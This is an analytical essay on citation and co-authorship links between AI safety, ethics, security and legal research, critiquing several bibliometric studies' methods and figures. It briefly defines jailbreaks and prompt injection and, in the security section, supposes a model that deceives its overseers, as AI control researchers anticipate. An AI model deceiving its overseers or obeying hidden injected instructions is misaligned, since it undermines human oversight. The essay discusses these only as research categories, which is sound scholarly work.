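How the two corpora were built also makes the comparison between safety and ethics less certain. The model treated every paper from FAccT and AIES as ethics, so a safety paper at AIES would count as an ethics paper that refers to safety. For the safety corpus, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose papers by subject and left out those on particular applications, such as electricity grids. Their list of organisations includes several that work on policy, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and RAND, whose staff probably have more reason than most engineers to discuss both fields. Of the 38 safety papers classed as bridging, 13 deal with public oversight, compared with one of the 21 bridging papers in ethics. A safety corpus drawn only from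 machine learning conferences might contain fewer bridging papers.

The rates also combine all years. The ethics papers go back to 2018, when there was much less safety research to cite, so some of the 75% reflects the age of the papers. Yearly rates would help separate this effect from a lack of interest.

### Studies that do count citations

Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, built a genuine citation network, but only around the ethics literature. They took the papers that FAccT had published, added every paper that cited one of them or that one of them cited, and ran a version of the Louvain algorithm that takes account of the direction of citations. They named each resulting group after the words in its papers' titles. The ten largest groups were:

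- social science, ethics and accountability
- fairness and machine learning
- explainability
- bias in word embeddings (numerical representations of words)
- bias in computer vision
- privacy and security
- recommender systems
- sponsored search and news media
- racial disparities
- strategic responses, such as people changing their behaviour to satisfy an algorithm

None of the groups is about alignment or catastrophic risk. But Toner and Acharya counted research on making models understandable as safety, and by their definition the explainability group would be largely safety research. That group was about as big as the one on fairness and machine learning, though less closely tied to the rest of the network.

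The database behind the network's main version also stops at FAccT 2020, and a second database, which reaches 2021, is missing some citation links. Safety research was still so small in 2020 that a group of safety papers could easily have missed the top ten, or the algorithm could have merged it into another group.

Laufer and colleagues also surveyed people connected with FAccT, asking which further values its research should address. The suggestions, from 36 people, included "safety." At least one respondent evidently thought the conference was neglecting safety, but may not have meant research on advanced AI.

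The closest equivalent for the safety side is *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), a survey of work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Its dataset contains 707 alignment preprints and 1,679 papers they cite. The survey used the cited papers only to train a program to recognise alignment research, and nobody sorted them by field. Sorting them would show what share of the alignment literature's references went to ethics before 2022.

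*Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) compares citations from inside and outside a set of 692 papers on bias in AI. Papers on general fairness received about 28 citations in total for each one from within the set, while papers on health care received about 77. Shrestha and colleagues read the lower figure as a sign that fairness research relies heavily on its own foundations. But the ratio depends just as much on how complete the set is. The 692 papers are a small part of the ethics literature, so many of the outside citations must come from fairness researchers whose papers are not in the set. It is unknown how many come from safety papers.

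Their data show how a few papers could dominate any count of cross-field citations. The average paper had 93.5 citations, but the median paper had nine, and the three most-cited papers received more than a fifth of the total. The second most cited, with 5,297 citations, is a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Because of its subject, it is probably one of the ethics papers that safety researchers cite most.

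### What a direct count would require

A direct count looks feasible. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026) did one for a much smaller literature, on drawing insights from tables, to test whether researchers cite papers that share their label for a task and overlook similar work under other names. The method has four steps:

1. A program reads the reference list of each paper from its PDF. In this case it found 8,473 references in 180 papers.
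2. A second program matches the references to the titles of papers in the set. It tries the full title first, then the part before the subtitle, then an approximate match. It accepts a match on a shortened title only if the first authors agree.
3. A person adds the links that the programs missed, here 40 of them, for a total of 999.
4. Each paper gets the label that its own text uses, and the researcher calculates whether citations stay within labels more than chance would predict.

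Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh already have the full text of more than 3,500 safety and ethics papers and have released their labels and code. At the same average of 47 references per paper, the first step would yield about 166,000 references, which a program could easily process. Roytburg and Miller took some of their abstracts from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two databases that also record references, so much of the citation data for their conference papers should be available there.

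The result would still depend on what the corpus includes. An ethics paper that criticises ideas about superintelligence may well cite Bostrom's book or a forum post, and a corpus of research papers would contain neither. The count would then miss some citations from ethics to safety, most likely in papers that argue with safety's founding ideas. Adding the most-cited books and posts by hand would fix part of the problem.

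## Do AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together?

AI safety and AI ethics researchers do write papers together, but much less often than they would if field made no difference. Nearly all the evidence comes from a study by Roytburg and Miller, published as a preprint in December 2025 and in conference proceedings in July 2026. They report a homophily of 83.1%, meaning that about five in six links between authors join two people in the same field. They also report that 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields, and conclude that the connection depends on a small number of people. The preference for co-authors in one's own field is real, though probably weaker than 83.1% suggests. The concentration of these chains among a few authors would be much the same between any two groups in the same network.

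### The authors in the network

Of the 6,442 papers, 2,156 (a third) come from language-processing conferences, 2,825 from four general AI conferences, 1,349 from the two ethics conferences and 112 from the security conference SaTML. The keywords used to sort papers into safety and ethics are broad. The ethics list includes "hate speech", "misinformation" and "copyright" as well as "algorithmic fairness", and the safety list includes "interpretability" and "human feedback". A computational linguist who builds hate speech filters is therefore likely to count as an ethics author, even if they have never been to FAccT.

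Each author's label comes from the combined scores of that person's papers, so anyone whose papers use terms from both lists is mixed. Roytburg and Miller kept only authors with at least two papers, because homophily would otherwise depend on how many single-paper authors each side had. (Two people whose only paper is a joint one always get the same label.) The filter changes the population a great deal:

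| Authors | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paper (16,126, left out) | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| Two or more papers (4,564, kept) | 27% | 22% | 51% |

Just over half the authors in the network are mixed, some of them by accident. About 9.5% of papers contain terms from both lists, so an author who always worked on one side would still have an 18% chance of a mixed label after two papers and a 26% chance after three. Accidental labels alone would make half the authors mixed only if the typical author had about seven papers, which seems far too many when authors need only two to be included. Many of the mixed authors must have published on both sides, at least as the keywords define them.

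That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI safety and AI ethics are two closed communities, but it resembles what happens elsewhere. In *Mixing Patterns in Interdisciplinary Collaboration Networks*, Feng and Kirkley (2020) studied 2,022 authors who wrote about AI in education. Individual authors had published in several disciplines but tended to write with people whose backgrounds resembled their own, so fields can mix more within one person's career than within a team.

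### What the 83.1% counts

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaboration between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". Their own figures rule this out. They also report that 73.5% of safety authors' links go to other safety authors, and that 68.2% of ethics authors' links go to other ethics authors. If safety–ethics links are the only other kind, there are 2.77 safety–safety links and 2.14 ethics–ethics links for every link that crosses. The share that stays on one side is then

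(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

which is exactly the published figure. Roytburg and Miller give nine more sets of three percentages, for other versions of the networks, and all nine fit the same formula to within rounding. Mixed authors therefore do not appear as a separate group in the calculation.

Leaving out the mixed authors would not produce these numbers either. Under the labelling rule, a safety-only author and an ethics-only author can never have written a paper together, so without the mixed authors there would be no links across the divide and homophily would be 100%. Unless the network used labels that the paper does not describe, Roytburg and Miller must have assigned each mixed author to one side, perhaps the side with more matching keywords. The 83.1% is then the share of links between people who lean the same way, and half of those people have published work that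 touches both sides.

The figure also needs a chance level for comparison, which neither version of the paper gives. Both state only that the result is significant against shuffled labels and rewired links, with p far below 0.01. A proper null model can change a finding about homophily. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities in the Computer Science coauthorship network* (2025) controlled for each person's number of collaborators and did not find the preference among men for male co-authors that some earlier studies had reported. It attributes the difference either to such controls or to computer science being different from other fields.

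The missing value can be estimated from the same three percentages. They imply that safety authors account for about 55% of the ends of co-authorship links and ethics authors for 45%, so random pairing would put 0.55² + 0.45², or about 51%, of links within a single field. The real network is about two thirds of the way from that level to complete separation.

In Feng and Kirkley's network, 81% of co-author pairs shared a main discipline, nearly the same as Roytburg and Miller's 83.1%. But 75% of the pairs who had never written together also shared one, because most of the researchers were computer scientists. Feng and Kirkley's network is therefore only about a quarter of the way from chance to complete separation. Safety and ethics researchers' preference for co-authors in their own field is strong by comparison.

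### How much of the preference comes from the labels

The comparison is not quite fair, because Feng and Kirkley took each author's discipline from a full publication record, whereas Roytburg and Miller labelled authors partly by the papers they had written together. Labelling authors this way can make co-authors look alike even when nobody prefers either side, as an invented example shows. Two researchers write one paper together, and each writes one other paper with somebody else. A coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, and another decides the label of any author with one of each. The two co-authors get the same label 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for strangers, because the joint paper counts towards both labels. If they wrote both of their papers together, they would have the same mix of safety and ethics papers.

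The network of papers avoids this problem because each paper's label comes from its own title and abstract, whoever wrote it. Two papers are linked if they share an author, so the network shows whether people who write several papers stay on one side. Homophily is 71.2%, compared with a chance level of about 52%, estimated in the same way. This puts the network roughly 40% of the way from chance to complete separation. Nearly three in ten links join a safety paper to an ethics paper.

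Roytburg and Miller explain the lower figure differently. They think a few people who write on both sides make the literature look more integrated than the community of authors is. That may be part of it, since an author with 20 papers creates 190 links between papers and an author with two creates only one. But I would also expect removing the circular labels to lower the figure, and I can't tell from the published tables how much each explanation contributes.

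Noisy keywords have the opposite effect, making the fields look less separate than they are. If one paper in ten were mislabeled at random, a literature about 60% of the way to complete separation would appear to be 40% of the way. The true strength of the preference is probably between the estimates from the two networks.

Neither null model accounts for where people work or publish. Researchers mostly write with colleagues from their own department and discipline, and the fields contribute different topics to the corpus. Shuffling the labels only among authors who publish at the same conference would show how much of the preference remains after accounting for venue. The published figures also pool all six years, and nearly half of the papers are from 2024 and 2025, so they cannot show whether the two sides are moving apart. Roytburg and Miller released their code and filtered data with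 the proceedings version, so other researchers could run the shuffling test and calculate homophily for each year.

### Do a few people hold the two sides together?

A bridge author is a researcher whose papers connect two groups that otherwise have few links. To find out how much depends on such people, Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics authors and counted how many of these chains pass through the best-connected authors. The top 1%, about 46 people, are on 58.0% of them, and the top 5%, about 228 people, are on 88.1%. (Both abstracts attribute the second figure to 5% of papers, but the table counts authors.)

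Most of this concentration does not depend on who works on safety and who works on ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled those labels without changing the network, the top 5% of authors were still on 86.4% of the chains, and the top 1% were on 52.9%. The best-connected authors are on most of the short routes between any two sets of people in the network, including sets chosen at random. The real labels add 1.7 percentage points for the top 5% and 5.1 for the top 1%, which are small but statistically significant differences.

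Such concentration is common in co-authorship networks. In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, Newman calculated every shortest path in a network of about 44,000 physicists. On average, 64% of a scientist's shortest paths to everyone else ran through a single collaborator, and another 17% through a second.

Roytburg and Miller also removed the best-connected authors, up to 200 of them, and recalculated the shares. They conclude that the connection is fragile and that it decays much faster than in the null models. Their table contradicts this. It gives the share of chains that pass through the top 5%:

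| Authors removed | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 150 | 64.3% | 59.8% | 28.9% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The real network loses 37 points, the shuffled one 39 and the rewired one 59. If anything, the real network holds up slightly better.

The most dramatic number in the fragility argument is the share of the top 1%, which falls to 0.0% after 100 authors are removed. It also falls to 0.0% in both null models. The most likely reason is that the top 1%, about 46 people, were among the 100 that Roytburg and Miller removed, and no chain can pass through a removed author. If they had re-ranked the remaining authors after each removal, there would always have been a top 1%, and its share could hardly have been exactly zero while the top 5% still had 81.8%.

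The table shows which authors the remaining chains pass through, not how connected the communities are. The blogger bradleclerc misreads this number in *Closing the Gap*, writing that connectivity between the communities drops to zero without the top 1% of bridge authors, when there are plainly chains left. The preprint's abstract claimed that removing a few authors or papers "dramatically increases network segregation". The proceedings version dropped that sentence from the abstract, but the body still describes the connection as extremely fragile.

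Removing the best-connected authors does raise homophily, from 83.1% to 85.8% after 100 removals and to 90.7% after 400, about 9% of the network. This is better evidence that well-connected people do much of the co-writing between the two fields. But they usually have many papers too, so removing them leaves authors with few papers, whose labels depend most on the work they wrote with each other. Some of the rise would therefore happen even if the removed authors were no more inclined than others to write with people in the other field.

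In the paper network, homophily among safety papers rises from 46.5% to 62.0% over the same removals. Roytburg and Miller infer that safety's contact with ethics is concentrated in a few hub papers. But most of the hubs seem to have been ethics papers, and safety papers' share of link ends rises from about 39% to 54% as the hubs are removed. That change alone would raise the safety homophily expected by chance from about 25% to 37%, which accounts for much of the observed rise.

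### How many steps apart are they?

Two people who have written a paper together are one step apart, and a co-author's co-author is two steps away. Roytburg and Miller calculated the share of author pairs within a given number of steps of each other. The preprint's appendix gives the full results, which the proceedings version omits:

| Steps | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics | Gap between fields significant? |
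|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% | Yes (p < 0.05) |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% | No |

The last column compares safety–ethics pairs with the average of the two other columns, which obscures the difference between those columns. Unexpectedly, at both five and seven steps, an ethics author is more likely to have a chain to a given safety author than to another ethics author. The gap between the fields is narrow at three and five steps. The clearest contrast is that safety authors are fairly well connected to one another, while ethics authors are scattered among many small groups.

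Roytburg and Miller's main text compares the 16.9% with 21.5%, the value they expected if labels were random, which makes the gap look wider. This comparison seems to use the wrong population. Shuffling labels doesn't change the network, so the expected value for a cross-field pair is the average over all pairs. If there are about as many safety authors as ethics authors, the average in the table is about 18.5%. It could reach 21.5% only if safety authors outnumbered ethics authors by nearly five to one. The shuffle probably also gave safety and ethics labels to mixed authors, who are likely to have more papers and collaborators than other authors. Compared with 18.5%, the shortfall is 1.6 points instead of 4.6.

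The paper also reports a distance that treats repeat collaborators as closer, so two people with two joint papers are half a step apart. On this measure, 80% of safety–safety pairs are within a distance of 6.0. Covering 80% of safety–ethics pairs takes a greater distance, but Roytburg and Miller do not state how much greater, and they describe the average distances as similar.

The number of co-authorship steps between two researchers is only a rough guide to how much contact they have. Newman traced the shortest path between Duncan Watts and László Barabási, who knew each other and each other's work on networks, and part of it ran through a paper on spin glasses, a topic in the physics of magnets. Similarly, safety and ethics researchers who meet at every NeurIPS could be six steps apart, while two who have never heard of each other could be three steps apart through a statistician.

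### A network of safety papers alone

Social science doctoral students at Columbia University have built a smaller, safety-only network of 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. More than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected component, meaning a chain of co-authors links any two of them. That is slightly above the range Newman found in other sciences, from 57% in a patchy collection of computer science preprints to 93% in biomedicine. Institutional assortativity is only 0.087, so institutions mix almost at random.

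On those numbers, safety researchers at universities, companies and non-profit organisations mix far more with each other than with ethics researchers. The students describe the field as a trading zone, Galison's term for groups that exchange ideas without merging.

This result is partly due to how they chose the papers. They wanted the works that practitioners regard as essential, so they began with landmark papers, then added others found through social media, forums and searches for prominent researchers' publications. They checked the list against four expert reading lists. A collection that starts from prominent people is bound to contain many papers that share an author. Landmark papers also tend to have long author lists, each of which connects dozens of people at once. Their corpus has about nine different authors per paper, compared with about three in Roytburg and Miller's. In that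 larger, less selective corpus, only 40% of safety pairs are within seven steps of each other.

The students' finding about bridge authors has a similar weakness. People who list different affiliations on different papers make up less than 10% of all authors but more than 60% of the quarter with the highest betweenness, which is a count of the shortest paths between other authors that pass through a person. Anyone with only one paper in the corpus has a betweenness of zero, because their co-authors are all directly linked to each other. Listing different affiliations takes at least two papers, so the group with several affiliations leaves out these one-paper authors, who make up nearly everyone with no chance of a high score.

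Universities may also look more central than they are. They rank above Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the network, although each of those companies has more papers in it than any university. Much safety research comes from fellowship programmes whose mentors work at other institutions, and a fellow who is also a graduate student may list their university as their affiliation. One such programme, MATS, has contributed to about 185 papers, almost as many as the whole corpus contains. The students plan to repeat the analysis on a larger and less selective set of papers.

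## Is AI security research part of AI safety or a separate literature?

Roytburg and Miller's method could also show whether safety and security researchers write papers together, but no study seems to have used it for that. They sorted even the SaTML papers into safety or ethics, with no separate label for security. The available evidence, from definitions, venues and topic counts, suggests that the two fields have partly merged. About a quarter of the safety papers at machine learning conferences are about attacks on AI models or defences against them. Security conferences also publish a separate, growing body of work on AI, but almost no study of safety research has covered those conferences.

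### Accident or attack

Lin and colleagues separate AI safety from AI security by intent. A security problem needs an adversary, something worth attacking and a weakness to exploit. A chatbot inventing medical advice is a safety problem, but a user tricking it into writing malicious code is a security problem.

Qi and colleagues also distinguish safety work, which protects the world from the system, from security work, which protects the system from attackers. This test usually agrees with the one based on intent, but the two can conflict over misuse. A fraudster who asks an ordinary chatbot to draft scam emails intends harm, which suggests a security problem. But the fraudster has not attacked the chatbot, and the victims are outside it, which suggests a safety problem.

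Intent can also be hard to judge. Qi and colleagues mention people who provoke a chatbot out of curiosity or for fun, as some did with Microsoft's Tay in 2016. A model that pursued its own goals would also be hard to classify. Lin and colleagues list power-seeking under safety, but a model that deceived its overseers would be a deliberate opponent, and AI control researchers plan for it much as security researchers plan for an intruder.

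The distinction affects what counts as success. In the usual notation, the goals that Qi and colleagues describe for safety training and for security are, respectively,

average case: min over θ of E[L(θ, x)]

worst case: min over θ of E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ)]

where θ is the model's parameters, x is an input, L is the penalty for a bad answer, E is the average over inputs, and δ is any change to the input that the attacker can make. Suppose a training method cuts harmful answers from 5% of ordinary requests to 0.1%. It has done well by the first standard, but if one reworded request still works every time, it has failed by the second. Qi and colleagues think that both judgements can be right, and that a method which fails against attackers may still prevent many accidents.

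### Who admits adversaries

In a 2023 call for proposals on safe machine learning, the US National Science Foundation listed topics such as reliability under uncertainty and safe behaviour in unfamiliar settings, but excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries". Qi and colleagues point out that a separate programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded that work.

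The USENIX Security Symposium applies the opposite rule. Its 2027 conference will accept papers on robustness only if they involve an adversary who deliberately affects the system. The organisers will reject papers on robustness to noisy data as out of scope, without review. Authors must also describe the attacker they have in mind and how practical the attack is. This requirement addresses a warning in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) that research concentrated on a few types of attack, such as adversarial examples, that might not be plausible in the real world.

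Vansteenhuyse (2026) lists four leading conferences in computer security: USENIX Security, NDSS, IEEE S&P and ACM CCS. CCS has hosted AISec, a workshop on AI and security, since 2008, according to a timeline in *SoK* (2016), a survey of machine learning in security. The workshop held its nineteenth meeting in November 2026.

SaTML is much newer. In the call for papers for its first meeting, held in February 2023, *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Papernot (2022) said the conference would help develop "a unified, coherent scientific community". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024* reports that a year later Papernot, one of the conference's chairs, said a community that had been meeting at workshops and other conferences "now [had] its own home". SaTML also takes papers on fairness and interpretability, so its scope is broader than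 USENIX Security's.

Security work on AI has never been confined to security venues. Lin and colleagues cite a 2012 ICML paper on poisoned training data, a 2017 IEEE S&P paper on testing the robustness of neural networks, and a 2023 AISec paper on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. *Landseer* (2026), a study of defences for machine learning, drew on 54 works, of which 28 came from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR and seven from the four leading security conferences. The sample is small and was not chosen to represent the field, but it suggests that a search of only security conferences would miss many of the defences.

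### Has safety absorbed security?

Silva and Oduro assigned 422 of their 2,182 safety papers to red-teaming, which tests a model by attacking it, and 127 to adversarial robustness, together 25.2%. The separate classification of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 put 286 of 2,328 in red-teaming and 298 in adversarial robustness, together 25.1%. The combined shares are almost identical but the split is very different, perhaps because Silva and Oduro also included language-processing conferences, or because the two models used different boundaries between attacking a system and making it robust.

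Which safety topic was largest in a given year also depends on how papers are counted. At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability passed it in 2023. In Silva and Oduro's corpus, interpretability and related work already led in 2020, with 55.9% of safety papers. That was only about 19 papers, so relabeling a few could change the order. Silva and Oduro also classed the robustness of narrow image-recognition models as reliability research. This excluded much of the older work on adversarial examples, which Toner and Acharya had counted as safety.

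Under Silva and Oduro's rules, an attack on an image classifier counts as reliability research, while an attack on a language model counts as safety research. The safety count therefore rose as researchers moved from image classifiers to chatbots, even where similar researchers were doing similar work.

Author affiliations fit this explanation. In the classification of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation, programme or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with available full text did. These are minimum figures, because the list of organisations was incomplete. They still suggest that most people now writing "safety" papers come from outside the community that founded the field, and security researchers are probably among them.

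AI research has grown at the security conferences, which suggests that safety has not simply absorbed security. Programme co-chair Christina Pöpper writes on the NDSS website that AI security was the most common topic among submissions to NDSS 2025. It was also the most common among both accepted and rejected papers, according to the conference's statistics (NDSS, 2025). Submissions on all topics nearly doubled from the year before, from 694 to 1,311. Pöpper suspects that part of the rise came from a better position in Chinese conference rankings, so AI may not explain all of it. The 265 papers accepted for NDSS 2026 include work on jailbreaks, a topic that Silva and Oduro count as safety when it appears at NeurIPS.

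### One jailbreak paper, several labels

Whether security looks like part of safety depends largely on how a study classifies jailbreak research. Critics have questioned whether jailbreaks matter, because the dangerous instructions a jailbroken chatbot gives are often too crude to use. Qi and colleagues reply that breaking restrictions that a developer meant to hold is a security failure whatever the chatbot then produces, and that any harm that follows is a safety matter. On this view, a jailbreak paper belongs to both fields, but most classifiers assign only one label.

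The table applies four existing rules to four kinds of paper.

| Subject of the paper | Lin and colleagues | Silva and Oduro | US science foundation's 2023 programme | USENIX Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks of chatbots | Security | Safety | Outside safety | In scope |
| Adversarial examples for image classifiers | Security | Reliability | Outside safety | In scope |
| Extracting training data from language models | Security | Safety | Outside safety | In scope |
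| Keeping an image classifier accurate on noisy photographs | Safety | Reliability | Safety | Out of scope |

The third row covers the GPT-2 study by Carlini and colleagues. It would have counted as a safety paper under Silva and Oduro's rule if it had appeared at NeurIPS instead of USENIX Security.

The choice affects the comparison between safety and ethics. In Silva and Oduro's count for 2025, safety led ethics by only 69 papers. If a study treated red-teaming and adversarial robustness as security, and their share that year was the same as in the whole period, safety would lose about 320 papers and would not have overtaken ethics. At the seven machine learning and language-processing conferences, safety would still lead by about 940 to 836, unless the share in 2025 was above a third. Moving all the red-teaming papers to security goes too far, because developers also use red-teaming to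 look for accidental failures. But some work that Silva and Oduro filed elsewhere, such as part of their 124 papers on safeguards, also deals with attackers.

How papers are labelled matters even more for citations. Jailbreak papers usually have to cite the training methods they defeat. Suppose 100 of them each cite five papers on alignment training. Those 500 citations stay within one literature if jailbreak papers count as safety, but if they count as security, the citations run from security to safety and make the two fields look closely connected.

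Counting how often papers use "safety" and "security" is no more reliable. Qi and colleagues searched Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in connection with AI security, although attackers were an obvious concern for a public model. They also note that Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both ideas, so a Chinese-speaking author's use of "safety" or "security" in an English abstract may only reflect a translation choice. This could affect many security papers, since authors from China had 96 papers accepted at NDSS 2025, compared with 97 for authors from the United States.

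### The institutes that changed their names

The British government gave "AI security" another meaning when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, nevertheless said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start.

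"Security" here means protecting a country from people who misuse AI, whereas computer security researchers mostly protect AI systems from attackers. The institute's remit also extends beyond misuse. In a statement ten days later, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), a minister warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. Lin and colleagues would class risks from the models as safety, so the British institute still covers part of that field under a security name.

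In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from its name without adopting "security". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave it the job of testing for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and of looking for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems. By November 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

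These changes make the names a poor basis for sorting papers, since work from the AI Security Institute may concern loss of control. They don't show whether researchers in the two fields read each other more or less than before. The American centre has also stopped publishing its research, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) notes, so its current work cannot appear in a citation network.

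### The missing citation count

No published study appears to measure citations or co-authorship between AI safety research and the four leading security conferences. None of the four is among the ten conferences covered by Silva and Oduro or the twelve covered by Roytburg and Miller. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh asked only whether safety and ethics papers refer to each other. Bibliometric studies of the security conferences were published in 2020 and 2022, before most research on jailbreaks.

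*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) comes closest to providing citation data. It examined the papers cited in 21 surveys and 16 "systematisation of knowledge" papers, a kind of review common in computer security, to compare the attention given to attacks and defences. Its authors acknowledge that this sample may miss work on safety and alignment. The sample also reflects what review writers chose to cite. Those who think of alignment as another field would leave it out, which would make security look more separate than it is in ordinary security papers.

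The two fields share at least some researchers. Carlini, whose GPT-2 paper appeared at USENIX Security, also co-wrote the 2021 agenda with Dan Hendrycks and others that placed many security problems within safety. Matt Fredrikson published a privacy attack on machine learning models at CCS in 2015, and in 2024 co-wrote a paper with Hendrycks on making language models resist attacks. Both researchers could be unusual, and a co-authorship network would show whether they are.

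Extending an existing corpus to cover AI security would mean adding the four main security conferences and removing papers that only use AI as a tool, such as for detecting malware or intruders. USENIX already asks authors to make this distinction by submitting papers that use machine learning to detect intrusions under network security, and papers on prompt injection under the security of machine learning. If the conferences released these categories, researchers could use labels that authors chose themselves, without first having to decide whether jailbreaks belong to safety.

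## Do legal scholars and AI researchers cite each other?

Some AI researchers cite legal scholars, but the evidence covers only computer scientists who study how to explain AI decisions. They seem to have cited legal scholarship only a few dozen times by the end of 2022, and nearly half of those citations went to one article. No study appears to have counted how often legal scholars cite AI research. Such a count would be difficult because lawyers put their references in footnotes and cite courts and legislatures as well as scholars, and because an older field that does something else is also called "AI and law".

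### Two literatures with one name

In an early example of the older field's computer models of legal reasoning, Marek Sergot and colleagues published the British Nationality Act in 1986 as a logic program, a set of rules from which a computer could work out whether somebody was a citizen. The field's main conference first met in 1987, according to *Return of the AI* (Rosca, Covrig and colleagues, 2020). Its journal, *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, followed in 1992. Serena Villata and colleagues' review of the journal's third decade, listed on PhilArchive, describes a shift from hand-written rules to machine learning on legal texts.

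Most of this work is computer science. Rankless' profile of the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law* assigns 404 of its 579 papers to AI and 104 to law, with some papers in more than one category. *Natural Language Processing in the Legal Domain*, a survey by Hartung, Katz and colleagues (2023, later extended), covers 932 technical papers from 2013 to 2024. It leaves out essays, commentaries and other non-technical writing, which excludes nearly all scholarship on regulating AI. Only one of the 30 most-cited papers, on copyright violations by language models, is clearly about how the law applies to AI. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the 2021 safety agenda, also co-wrote the 14th most-cited paper, which introduces a dataset for reviewing contracts.

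Rosca and colleagues came closest to measuring the legal scholarship about AI. They studied 3,931 articles from the legal database HeinOnline that appeared between 1960 and 2018 and contain the phrase "artificial intelligence", using a program to sort them into 35 topics by vocabulary. During the first AI boom, 45% of the articles dealt with trends in legal technology and 21% with information retrieval, although the published percentages suggest that only 38 articles date from that period. After deep learning arrived, the focus shifted to privacy, self-driving vehicles, military technology and the regulation of innovation. The number of articles rose sharply from 2016.

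Rosca and colleagues included any article that mentioned AI even once, so their total is too high as a count of articles about AI law. They judged only 18 of the 35 topics relevant to AI or digital technology. But their search missed articles that discuss "algorithms" or "big data" without mentioning AI.

For *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025), Kim, Jeong and colleagues searched Web of Science for more recent work. About 6,000 of the database's more than 220,000 AI studies mentioned governance or regulation. They then searched for the kinds of system that the EU's 2024 AI Act bans or treats as high-risk, and found 1,048 studies. They kept 558 after reading titles and abstracts, and 510 after removing duplicates.

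Few of the 510 articles seem to be legal scholarship. *Computer Law & Security Review*, with 12 articles, is the only law journal among the 14 leading sources. Education is the largest category, and "self-regulated learning", a term from educational psychology, is among the most frequent keywords. The search for "regulation" therefore probably picked up studies of how students manage their own work. The network Kim and colleagues built links keywords that appear in the same paper and contains no citations.

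### Footnotes, statutes and cases

Students edit most American law reviews and expect a source for almost every statement, so an article may have several hundred footnotes and no reference list. The footnotes cite statutes, court decisions and news reports as well as scholarship, and often include arguments too. They refer back to earlier notes with the word "supra", which is so common that Rosca and colleagues had to delete it before they could analyse the articles.

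A program that reads reference lists can mishandle legal sources, even in short papers by people who work in both fields. *SoK: Scope and Mission of CS&Law* (Feigenbaum and Weitzner, 2025) lists 15 publications at the end but cites a US Supreme Court decision and an Australian statute only in footnotes, so a program would miss both. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) includes court decisions in its numbered reference list, where a program would find them but could not match them to any paper.

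These habits can distort a comparison between fields. Suppose a law article has 300 references, of which 200 are to cases, statutes and news reports and five are to AI research. AI research makes up 1.7% of all the references but 5% of the references to scholarship. Only the 5% can be compared with a figure from computer science.

Legal scholars put signals such as "see", "but see" and "contra" before a source to show whether it supports or contradicts their statement. A program that could read these signals would probably identify hostile citations far better than a search for phrases such as "in contrast to".

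Most research on legal citation networks has studied court decisions. *Network Analysis in the Legal Domain* (2015) describes networks of decisions by the US Supreme Court, Canadian courts and the Dutch Supreme Court (15,053 cases). Such networks can show which decisions carry authority, but not whether legal scholars cite computer science papers.

### Legal research at computer science conferences

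Laufer and colleagues coded 9.9% of FAccT papers from 2018 to 2021 as law and 61.3% as science and engineering. Legal, social science and ethics papers became more common over the four years. Accountability research, however, mostly proposed auditing tools or industry standards and included little on regulation or how to enforce it.

None of the ten largest groups in the citation network is about law. Legal papers are probably in the broad group on social science, ethics and accountability. The most-cited paper in that group has a legal scholar, Andrew Selbst, as its first author. The lack of a separate law group could mean that legal and ethical work at FAccT are closely connected, or that the algorithm merged a small legal literature into a larger one.

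The share is even smaller across a wider set of ten conferences. Silva and Oduro classed 183 governance and law papers as ethics, or 4.3% of their ethics papers. Of these, 140 are on regulation and standards, 25 on AI in the public sector and 18 on anti-discrimination and rights law. They classed 28 of their safety papers (1.3%) as technical governance and policy. None of the ten conferences is a law venue, so these figures do not measure the size of AI law.

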